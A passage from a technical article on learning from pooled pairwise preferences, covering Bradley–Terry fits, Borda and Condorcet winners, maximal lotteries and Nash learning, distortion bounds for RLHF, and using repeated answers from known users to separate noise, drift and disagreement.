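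By contrast, Gölz and colleagues describe an older voting model in which anonymous answers are enough. Each user's utilities add up to 1, and the user votes for one option, choosing each with a probability equal to its utility. An option's share of the vote therefore estimates its average utility. This works because the probability of a vote is linear in utility, unlike the probability of winning a comparison.

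Stronger assumptions about the users might make the problem solvable. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) examines whether, in a population with two types of user, each following Bradley–Terry, the pooled probabilities determine both sets of strengths in all but a negligible set of cases. For n options, this model has 2n − 1 unknowns, n − 1 for each type and one for the share of users in the first type. Four options give seven unknowns but only six free entries in the table, so at least five options are needed. Shirali and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that extra assumptions might let analysts identify user types from anonymous data.

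The population with every entry at 0.5 would be one of the exceptions, because it has only two types of user and an analyst still can't tell from its table which option is special. Populations close to it would have entries close to 0.5, so telling them apart could take an enormous number of answers. An analyst also rarely knows how many types of user there are.

### When pooling keeps the right order

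Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling does preserve the order of average utilities under certain conditions. Each user's utility for an option is the option's average plus a personal deviation. These deviations must be independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option. The distribution must also meet a technical condition ensuring that even a small difference in averages affects some choices. The normal distribution and most other common ones meet it.

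Suppose A's average utility is higher than B's. The spread of opinion around each average is the same, so A's utilities have the same distribution as B's, but shifted upwards. A therefore beats any third option at least as often as B does, and it beats B more than half the time. This gives A the higher Borda score, and so the higher fitted score.

When two deviations are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, so the majority prefers the option with the higher average. The 85/15 example violates this condition because its differences are lopsided, with many small preferences for B and a few large ones for A. Real data could violate it whenever one response divides users and another is bland. Independence also fails if users who like one long answer tend to like others.

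The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and pooled answers may still give mostly the right order when it doesn't hold. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and labelled each pair of responses according to a randomly chosen type. A reward model trained on these anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average utilities, compared with 67.4% for DPO. Some of the errors are probably ordinary training errors rather than effects of pooling.

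Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method, distributional preference learning, that allows users to disagree about some responses more than others. In one version, the model gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation s instead of a single score. The probability that i beats j is

Φ((m(i) − m(j)) / √(s(i)² + s(j)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads each response's probability over ten possible scores.

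They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The type of prompt gave away which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one:

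| Training labels and method | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ten possible scores, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking compares responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions, which penalises a response that does well by one standard and badly by the other. It roughly halved how often harmful responses scored higher, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Without the cautious ranking, the same model scored the harmful response higher in 32.1% of pairs, more often than the single score did.

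The method's results also suggested that the data mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

These estimates of disagreement depend on the model's assumptions. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about who answered, no estimator that minimises an average penalty over the data can reliably recover how much users' utility differences vary. Distributional preference learning avoids this problem by assuming that scores for different responses vary independently. The version that uses means and standard deviations also assumes that the scores' distribution has a particular shape. In the HH-RLHF test, the researchers knew that the data mixed two standards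 because they had mixed them. If an analyst found the same 53% in an unfamiliar data set, it could equally come from users who disagree or who are inconsistent, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context.

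## Choosing an option from a pooled matrix

A developer who has only pooled comparisons still has to decide which responses a language model should give, and someone running a leaderboard has to rank some model first. When users disagree, reasonable rules for choosing an option can give different results on the same matrix. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, have compared such rules since the 1780s.

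### One table, two winners

Suppose 60% of users rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A is the Condorcet winner because 60% of users prefer it to each of the other options. B has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C, so the Borda rule picks B. If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit also puts B first, since it ranks options in the same order as their Borda scores.

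Either choice can be defended. A is the favourite of 60% of users but the last choice of the other 40%, while B is everyone's first or second choice. As with other pooled tables, either option could have the higher average utility, depending on how strong users' preferences are.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda rule as rewarding options more for being widely acceptable than for being strongly supported. It is usually criticised for favouring bland options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this could explain why some language models seem to give "the safe average" answer, even without deliberate safety training.

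Another criticism is that the Borda choice depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 under any of these rules. C could be just a slightly worse version of B, yet adding it makes B win.

### When every option loses to another

Some tables have no Condorcet winner. Suppose 40% of users rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, 20% rank them C, A, B and 5% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.75, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The Borda scores are 0.5 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.425 for C, so the Borda rule picks B, although 60% of users prefer A to B. Picking A or C would also go against a majority, since 60% prefer C to A and 75% prefer B to C.

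A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no option beats the lottery more than half the time on average. To find these probabilities, imagine a game in which two players each name an option. The payoff to the first player is the margin P(i,j) − P(j,i), where i is the first player's option and j is the second player's. The second player loses whatever the first player gains:

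| First player's option | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

A player who always names A will lose to an opponent who names C, so the player has to mix. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming each option. The average payoffs are

- 0.2c − 0.2b against A,
- 0.2a − 0.5c against B,
- 0.5b − 0.2a against C.

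The player wants none of these payoffs to be negative. Their sum, weighted by a, b and c respectively, is zero, so if all three probabilities are positive, each payoff must be zero. This gives b = c and a = 2.5b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery is 5/9 for A and 2/9 each for B and C.

The lottery favours A although B has the highest Borda score. B's large margin over C helps B against any lottery that includes C, and only A beats B.

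A lottery of this kind exists for any number of options, and a standard method called linear programming finds it quickly. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Researchers on dueling bandits later rediscovered it and named it the von Neumann winner, after the mathematician who proved that such games have an equilibrium.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability. The Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents each option beats more than half the time, also puts a Condorcet winner first:

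| Rule | 60/40 table | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | B |
| Condorcet winner | A | None |
| Copeland | A | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | A always | A 5/9, B 2/9, C 2/9 |

The rules also differ in how they treat duplicates. If we add two exact copies of A to the cycle, C's Borda score rises to 0.5125, while A's stays at 0.5 and B's falls to 0.4875. C becomes the Borda winner because it usually beats A and each of the copies. The lottery still gives A and its copies a combined probability of 5/9. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often express one answer in many similar ways, so the number of versions in a data set can depend on how the developer sampled them.

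Near-copies are harder for both rules to handle than exact copies, which are easy to remove. Suppose users prefer a reworded A to the original 50.1% of the time, and the two do equally well against B and C. The lottery then moves A's whole 5/9 probability to the reworded version. The answer itself is as likely as before, but the original wording is never chosen, because of a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

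### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt. A policy is therefore already a lottery over responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that users prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery.

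Instead of a reward model, the developer trains a preference model that reads two responses and estimates the probability that users prefer one to the other. The language model then learns to generate responses that beat others produced by itself or an earlier version. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. This approach matters only if the preference model can represent cycles. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the top-scoring response beats all the others, so the lottery would simply choose it.

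In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking it to choose a favourite colour from red, blue and green. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method related to Nash learning, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each of three populations.

In one population, 60% preferred blue over red over green, and 40% preferred red over green over blue. These are the preferences in the 60/40 table with the options renamed. The RLHF model almost always answered red, the Borda winner, while the self-play model almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both models answered blue. In a population with an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play model answered with each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although no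 colour had an advantage.

This confirms that training can reproduce the theory's predictions when there are three one-word answers and plenty of data on each pair. It does not test whether a preference model can accurately estimate margins for long responses that users have rarely compared.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Pooled comparisons do not, in general, identify the option with the highest average utility, but rules differ in how far they can fall short. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion:

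distortion = (highest average utility available) / (average utility of what the rule chooses),

taken for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that a rule can miss up to half of the available utility. They assume that each user gives every option a utility between 0 and 1, and that all users follow Bradley–Terry with the same inverse temperature β.

If each user gives one comparison and there are many options, they prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

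(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.53. The proof uses a population like the one described earlier, in which a small group strongly prefers one option and the majority slightly prefers the others. Every entry in the pooled matrix is 0.5, so a rule can only guess which option the small group prefers. In the earlier example, the average utilities were 0.199 and 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the majority's slight preference shrinks towards zero.

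The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. At β = 5, a very small difference in utility moves the choice probability by 1.25 times that difference, while the largest possible difference, 1, moves it by only 0.493. Small preferences therefore count for up to 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as much per unit of utility as large ones, and a rule that uses only the pooled probabilities cannot correct for this.

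Maximal lotteries lose no more than this factor. Write U(i) for the average utility of option i. Because of the two slopes, at β = 5 every entry satisfies

P(i,j) − ½ ≤ 1.25 U(i) − 0.493 U(j).

A maximal lottery beats every option at least half the time on average, including the option with the highest average utility. If we substitute the lottery for i and that best option for j, the left side is at least zero. So 0.493 U(best) is at most 1.25 U(lottery), which means U(best) is at most 2.53 times U(lottery).

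The Borda rule lacks this guarantee, because a high Borda score shows only that an option does well against an average opponent. The proof for Borda has to compare the chosen option with the average opponent, and then the average opponent with the best option, so the factor enters twice. Gölz and colleagues' formulas give these worst cases:

| β | Maximal lottery | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
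|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, the lottery's distortion is about β/2, while Borda's lies between about β and β²/4. When users are inconsistent, as at β = 1, the choice of rule hardly matters. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β might be about 4.6, if a user would choose the worst possible option over the best one in 1% of comparisons. The lottery's distortion would then be 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

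### When the model must stay close to its starting point

RLHF can do much worse than the Borda rule when the trained model has to stay near a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training. The scores then have to be right for the responses that the reference model tends to produce, not just for the best response overall. An example with β = 5 shows how this can fail:

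| Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

C is by far the best option. B beats it 3.1% of the time, mostly because of the small group that strongly prefers B, and A beats it 3.0% of the time. When users compare A with B directly, A wins 71% of the time.

Suppose that for each comparison of A with B, the data contain a thousand comparisons of A with C and a thousand of B with C. The Bradley–Terry scores have to match each option's total wins, so B gets a slightly higher score than A. This does no harm if the model can produce C. But if the reference model produces A and B equally often and almost never produces C, the limit on change may allow the model to move between A and B but not to C. RLHF then pushes it towards B, with an average utility of 0.025 instead of 0.195. Nash learning uses the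 direct comparison and chooses A.

In this example the loss is a factor of about 8. If we choose the small group's size to maximise the loss and set the majority's utility for A to 1/β, the factor is about 8.7 at β = 5 and about 640 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in this way. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Nash learning keeps the same bound as the maximal lottery in all these cases, measured against the best policy within the same distance of the reference model.

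The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that users compare and those that the reference model produces. Developers often reduce this mismatch by sampling pairs from the model they are about to train. A mismatch is more likely when they train on a public data set whose responses came from other models. When there is no mismatch, Gölz and colleagues know that RLHF's distortion can be as bad as Borda's lower bound, but not whether it can be worse.

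### Can RLHF ignore a unanimous preference?

We can ask whether a rule meets basic requirements, which social choice theorists call axioms, instead of measuring utility. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank i above j if every user prefers i to j. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can represent it.

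When each option has its own score, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that Bradley–Terry training can then violate both axioms. The same holds for a broad class of other penalties.

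The proof uses six responses with two features each. In a numerical version, the responses are a (2, 1), b (1, 1) and c (0, 0), along with near-copies a′ (1.99, 1), b′ (0.99, 1) and c′ (−0.01, 0.005). For 60% of users, the first feature is worth 1 and the second 4. For the other 40%, the first is worth −1 and the second 0.

Everyone prefers c′ to c. For the majority, the small amount of the second feature in c′ adds 0.02, which outweighs the 0.01 lost on the first. The minority prefers c′ because it has less of the first feature. But the weights that best fit the large differences between a, b and c are about 0.27 for the first feature and near zero for the second, so after training c′ scores slightly below c. The majority's ranking also puts c′ above c, so the fit violates both axioms, even though the majority's own weights would have reproduced that ranking exactly.

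The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not that they are common or serious. Here the fit gets a unanimous preference wrong only between two nearly identical responses. Developers also usually retrain the features along with the weights, which gives the reward model more freedom. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer reward models.

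Replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that, when scores are weighted sums, no rule that uses only the majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a modified Copeland rule that also uses unanimous preferences and satisfies both axioms.

### When RLHF does pick the Condorcet winner

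RLHF can violate such basic requirements, yet it works well in practice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, suggest that the way developers collect data prevents some of the failures. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, so every recorded entry is 0 or 1. If one response beats all the others in the record, its Borda score is 1. Every other response has lost at least once and scores lower, so the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner. This argument assumes that each response can have its own score, so it doesn't remove the problem with weighted features.

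Assuming one label per pair is plausible, since a second label would double the cost. But the result concerns the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's. In the 60/40 table, suppose a different random user labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B always beats C, so B wins both of its own with probability 0.4. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. RLHF would correctly find the recorded winner, but that winner would be B more often than A, even though A is the population's Condorcet winner.

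If one randomly chosen user labels all three pairs, the recorded winner is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. This is closer to how OpenAI collected data for an early version of RLHF, in which each labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. But a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If users divide 60/40 on a thousand similar prompts, a model that treats those prompts alike will learn the average of the users' labels. That average is the pooled matrix, in which B has the higher Borda score.

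Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with the Condorcet winner "largely incidental". When data has several labels per pair, they recommend training on the majority choice for each. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which picks A in the 60/40 table. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already combine labels this way. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

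### Objections to lotteries

A maximal lottery can give different answers to people who ask the same question. Language models usually sample their responses already, so this may be acceptable for choosing a poem. It is harder to defend for giving medical advice or deciding whether to refuse a request, where 2/9 of the people asking would get an answer that 75% of users consider worse than another.

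A lottery's shares can also change abruptly. In the cycle, suppose C's probability of beating A falls from 0.6 to 0.501. The lottery then gives A 71%, C 28% and B less than 1%. If that probability falls to 0.499, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's share drops to zero. It would take nearly a million answers to distinguish 0.501 from 0.5, so sampling noise would often determine whether C gets any share.

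A lottery reflects how strongly individual users feel only to the extent that their inconsistent answers reveal it. If 51% of users slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B, and everyone answers consistently, the lottery always chooses A. This is why the bound on distortion grows with β.

### Giving each option its share

Xiao and colleagues argue that producing only the winning response is unfair to the minority. If 60% of users prefer one response and 40% prefer another, they want a language model to give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With more than two responses, they require the ratio between any two responses' probabilities to equal the ratio of their wins against each other. Such probabilities exist only when the matrix fits the Bradley–Terry model. For responses with Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, whereas the Borda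 rule and the maximal lottery would always choose the first response.

The 60/40 table does not fit Bradley–Terry, so it needs another method. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits several weighted reward functions so that their combined choices match the pooled matrix. The only mixture of rankings that matches this table gives 60% weight to the ranking A, B, C and 40% to B, C, A. A system that picked between these rankings at random with those weights for each response would give A 60% of the time, B 40%, and C never. Some other tables, such as one where every entry is 0.5, match many mixtures, and the matrix alone doesn't show which is right.

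How well a proportional rule works depends on why answers vary. In an earlier example, an entry of 0.7 came from 40 users who preferred A and 60 who picked at random. A proportional rule would choose B 30% of the time, although nobody prefers it. If everyone prefers the correct answer to a factual question but 10% of labels are flipped, the rule would give the wrong answer 10% of the time. A uniform flip rate does not change a maximal lottery, because it shrinks every margin by the same factor.

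### Answering strategically

All these rules assume that people answer honestly, but users who know the rule can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the 60/40 table, the Borda rule picks B, although the majority prefers A. If more than a third of the majority claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score drops below A's 0.6 and A wins.

The minority cannot stop A from winning under a maximal lottery in that table, because they already vote against A in every comparison. But users can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under a maximal lottery. In the cycle, 35% of users rank the options B, C, A, and the lottery gives their last choice 5/9 of the probability. If they all claim to prefer C to B, C wins 60% of comparisons against each of the other options. C becomes the Condorcet winner, so these users get their second choice for certain. If B is worth 1 to them and A is worth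 0, they gain whenever C is worth more than 2/7.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if three or more options can win, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance sometimes gives a user an incentive to lie about their preferences, unless one person always decides the result. Picking a user at random and choosing their favourite option removes this incentive, but it can select an option that 99% of users dislike if the draw falls on someone in the other 1%.

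Users can also exaggerate when questions are repeated. Someone who slightly prefers A and would honestly choose it 60% of the time can raise A's entry by choosing it every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists incentives for truthful feedback among the problems RLHF designers have to solve. Paid annotators usually have little to gain from lying, since they don't know how developers will combine their answers and may never use the finished model. The incentive to lie is stronger on a public leaderboard, where a developer's supporters can vote repeatedly for its model if they recognise the model's style.

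## Using repeated answers from known users to separate noise, drift and disagreement

Suppose the members of three populations compare A with B over the course of a year:

- In the undecided population, every user picks at random each time.
- In the divided population, half of the users always choose A and the other half always choose B.
- In the switching population, every user chooses A until the end of June and B from July onwards.

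If the answers arrive evenly over the year, the entry for A over B is 0.5 in all three populations. An analyst can identify the switching population from the dates of the answers, because its entry is 1 in the first six months and 0 in the last six. But if half of its users had moved from A to B in July and the other half from B to A, the entry would be 0.5 on every date, and an estimate from a window of recent answers would show no change. To detect this kind of drift, or to distinguish the divided population from the undecided one, an analyst has to know which answers came from the same person and ask some people the same question more than once.

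### Splitting the variance

Record a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. If users choose A with probability P overall, the variance of an answer (its average squared distance from the mean) is P(1−P). Let p_u be user u's own probability of choosing A, so that P is the average of p_u over users. The variance of one user's answers is p_u(1−p_u), which averages P minus the average of p_u². The variance of p_u between users is the average of p_u² minus P². When we add the two, the averages of p_u² cancel:

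P(1−P) = average of p_u(1−p_u) + variance of p_u between users.

If a user's probability changes during the year, the within-user part splits again, into the variance of answers given on the same date and the variance of the probability over time. Here are the parts for the three populations, and for one in which half of the users choose A 80% of the time and the other half 20%:

| Population | On a given date | Over time | Between users |
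|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Switching | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Halves at 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |

A preference matrix contains only the total, which is 0.25 in every row.

### How often people agree with themselves

If a user answers the same question twice and the answers are independent, they agree with probability p_u² + (1−p_u)², which equals 1 − 2p_u(1−p_u). Averaged over users, agreement is therefore 1 minus twice the within-user variance. It is 0.5 in the undecided population and 1 in the divided one. If half the users have p_u = 0.8 and half have p_u = 0.2, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

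An analyst who observes 0.68 can infer that the within-user variance is (1 − 0.68)/2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.09 of the total variance for differences between users.

Repeated answers make the entry slightly less precise. With 1,000 answers from 1,000 different people, the standard error of the entry is 0.016. With two answers each from 500 people in the 0.8 and 0.2 population, it is 0.018, the same as with about 735 independent answers. But the repeats also let the analyst estimate the agreement rate to within 0.04, which is enough to rule out that everyone is undecided.

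The agreement rate measures how much users differ but not in what way. As with the comparisons repeated after three days, a rate of 0.68 could also mean that 36% of users have fixed preferences, here split evenly between A and B, and the rest pick at random. Distinguishing this population from the one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 requires more than two answers per user.

### Drift and the time between answers

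Drift makes agreement fall as the time between the two answers grows. Suppose that 5% of the users in the 0.8 and 0.2 population switch sides each month, equally often in each direction. The entry stays at 0.5, but the agreement rate changes:

| Time between answers | Users on their original side | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.68 |
| 1 month | 95% | 0.66 |
| 6 months | 77% | 0.60 |
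| 12 months | 64% | 0.55 |

The agreement rate after a very short time measures noise, and any later fall from that rate measures drift. An analyst would need about 250 pairs of answers at each interval to tell the six-month rate from the starting rate. The three-day study used a single interval, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency was drift. The kidney study came closer to the right design because it repeated the same six comparisons within and between sessions.

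### Indecision and random error

Repeated answers cannot separate indecision from random mistakes. Someone who chooses A 80% of the time may only lean towards A, or may always prefer A and click the wrong button one time in five. In either case, two of their answers to the same question will match 68% of the time.

Questions with known answers can help estimate the noise. If a user gets 90% of them right, a flip rate of 0.1 is a reasonable guess, and correcting for it turns an observed rate of 0.8 into (0.8 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.875. The remaining inconsistency is then in the user's preferences. But questions with a clear answer are usually easy, and people may make more mistakes on hard ones.

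Such questions are also scarce when the task is a matter of taste. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that differences in taste make it hard to tell whether an annotator is trying, and proposes using a reward model to build "golden questions" for checking. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two other checks, agreement with an expert and agreement with the annotator's own earlier answers. It describes the expert check as the industry's usual method but argues that this check can require many samples.

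For example, suppose a careful annotator and an expert each report their own preference 90% of the time, and their preferences match on 75% of pairs. The expert will agree with the careful annotator on 66% of answers and with an annotator who clicks at random on 50%. The careful annotator will agree with their own earlier answers 82% of the time, and the random clicker 50%. The gap between the two annotators is 32 points on self-agreement and 16 points on agreement with the expert, so detecting it through self-agreement takes roughly a quarter as many checks. An annotator who always picks the longer response would also pass the self-agreement check perfectly, but a golden question whose longer response is clearly wrong would expose that habit.

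### How many repeats a ranking needs

Gölz and colleagues proved that one comparison per user is not enough, in general, to determine which option has the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats would be enough. They assume that each user follows Bradley–Terry with the same known inverse temperature β, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user's preferences may differ from task to task.

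Two answers per user are not always enough to tell populations apart. In the earlier proof, 19.9% of users in one population strongly prefer A and the rest slightly prefer B, while a second population has the same preferences with A and B swapped. Both populations have a matrix entry of 0.5, and in both, users asked twice give the same answer 62% of the time. Telling them apart takes at least three answers per user. A wins all three comparisons for 23.8% of users when the small group favours A, but for 19.3% when it favours B.

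With d answers per user, an analyst can estimate how often users choose A once, twice in a row, and so on up to d times in a row. These frequencies are the averages of p, p², …, p^d across users, where p is a user's probability of choosing A. A user's utility difference is ln[p/(1−p)]/β, which no finite weighted sum of these powers can match exactly. Therefore, for any d, two populations can produce identical data but have opposite rankings by average utility. But as d grows, the possible gap in average utility between such populations shrinks very quickly.

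Aiyer and Shao prove that log(1/Δ) repeats per user and task are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant that depends on β, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average utilities. At β = 1, their bound for one method implies that 12 repeats are enough for a gap of 0.1, 18 for 0.01 and 24 for 0.001. Repeats do not replace new users, whose number still has to grow as 1/Δ².

At β = 5, the same bound requires about 380 repeats for a gap of 0.1. Someone with a strong preference almost never chooses the other option, and the strength of the preference can be estimated only from those rare choices. Nobody will answer one question hundreds of times, though another method might need far fewer repeats.

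### Why simple averaging fails

The obvious method is to estimate each user's utility difference from that user's repeated answers and then average the estimates. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the true difference lies between −1 and 1, and the method limits the estimates to that range. This biases the estimates. For example, if a user's true difference is 1, errors can only make the estimate too low.

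One of Aiyer and Shao's simulations shows the effect. In about a third of cases (33.9%), the user prefers the first of two options by 1, and in the rest the user prefers the second by 0.49. The average difference is 0.015 in favour of the first. With β = 1 and four repeats, the estimates average:

| | 33.9% of cases | 66.1% of cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 1 | −0.49 | 0.015 |
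| Simple averaging | 0.644 | −0.353 | −0.015 |
| Corrected method | 0.887 | −0.453 | 0.001 |

Simple averaging shrinks the strong preference more than the weak one, so it ranks the two options in the wrong order. Adding more users would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

The corrected method relies on a standard series for the log-odds:

ln[p/(1−p)] = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …,

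where q = 1−p. Repeats can estimate each of the first d terms without bias, because p^k is the probability of k wins in a row. If A wins w of the d comparisons, the method estimates the utility difference as

[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−w))] / β,

and treats an empty sum as zero. On average, this equals the first d terms of the series divided by β. The terms left out shrink geometrically, which is why the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ.

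A third method, named after Russian roulette, draws a random, usually small number of repeats for each user and task. It divides each term by the probability of reaching that term, so the rare long runs compensate for those that stopped early. The average number of repeats stays constant however small the gap is.

The results below show how many repeats each method needed to get the whole ranking of five language models right, given unlimited users:

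| Test | Smallest gap | Simple averaging | Corrected | Roulette, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar users | 0.015 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated, very different users | 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Simulated, very different users | 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Arena-based, actual mix of prompts | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arena-based, hardest mix of prompts | 0.005 | 96 | 4 | 1.8 |

The minimum number of repeats can be impractical. With four repeats, the corrected method's margin in the example is only 0.001, which would take about five million users and tasks to detect. With 32 repeats, the corrected method recovered the full simulated ranking in 99.9% of runs with 100,000 users and tasks. The roulette method did so in 91% of runs, using far fewer answers.

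The Arena-based tests are less alarming than the simulations. Aiyer and Shao grouped the prompts in a public data set into 30 clusters and constructed the utilities from a separate Bradley–Terry fit for each cluster. With the actual mix of prompts, a single comparison gave the right order. Simple averaging failed only after they reweighted the clusters, by up to a factor of five, to make the problem as hard as possible. The clusters describe differences between prompts, not between people, so the tests do not measure how much Arena's users disagree.

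### Too few repeats, and too much memory

Existing leaderboard data contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 data set had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 votes each. Visitors choose their own prompts, so a user's votes rarely repeat a question.

The method also assumes that a user's repeated answers are independent, and memory can break this assumption. Suppose undecided users remember their earlier answer 60% of the time and repeat it to be consistent. They will agree with themselves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. An analyst who assumed independence would attribute 0.15 of the variance to differences between users, although there are none.

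Waiting longer between repeats makes users less likely to remember their earlier answers, but leaves more time for their preferences to drift. Mixing in other questions, as Tversky did with his gambles, also makes earlier answers harder to remember. On a leaderboard, each repeat could use new responses from the same two language models, but then a user's answers would also vary because the responses differ.

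### Finding types of user

With 1,000 users and 100 options, there are almost five million probabilities, one for each user and pair of options. No study could repeat every question enough times to estimate them all. Analysts can reduce the problem by assuming that users resemble one another.

Suppose two equally common types of user choose A over B with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Someone who chooses A twice belongs to the first type with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The analyst can then predict that person's other choices from the answers of other users of that type.

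In practice, the analyst has to discover the types from the same answers. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) first calculate each user's net wins for each option, the number of times the user chose it minus the number of times the user rejected it. They then group users with similar net wins and fit one Bradley–Terry model to each group.

Net wins make users comparable even if they have no pair in common. If one user chose A over B and another chose A over C, A has a net win of 1 for both. With 100 options, each user has 100 net wins instead of 4,950 possible comparisons, most of which are missing. In numerical experiments, grouping users by net wins was more accurate than grouping them by the raw comparisons.

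Wu and colleagues prove that the method assigns almost all users to the correct type, and that a few misplaced users have little effect on the fitted scores. When there are about as many options as users, each user needs to make about r² comparisons, multiplied by logarithmic factors, where r is the number of types. However, the constants in the proof are very large. For two types, 1,000 users and 100 options, the condition would require more than 220,000 comparisons per user, although there are only 4,950 pairs of options. The proof therefore shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but it doesn't give a practical sample size.

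### A score table with few dimensions

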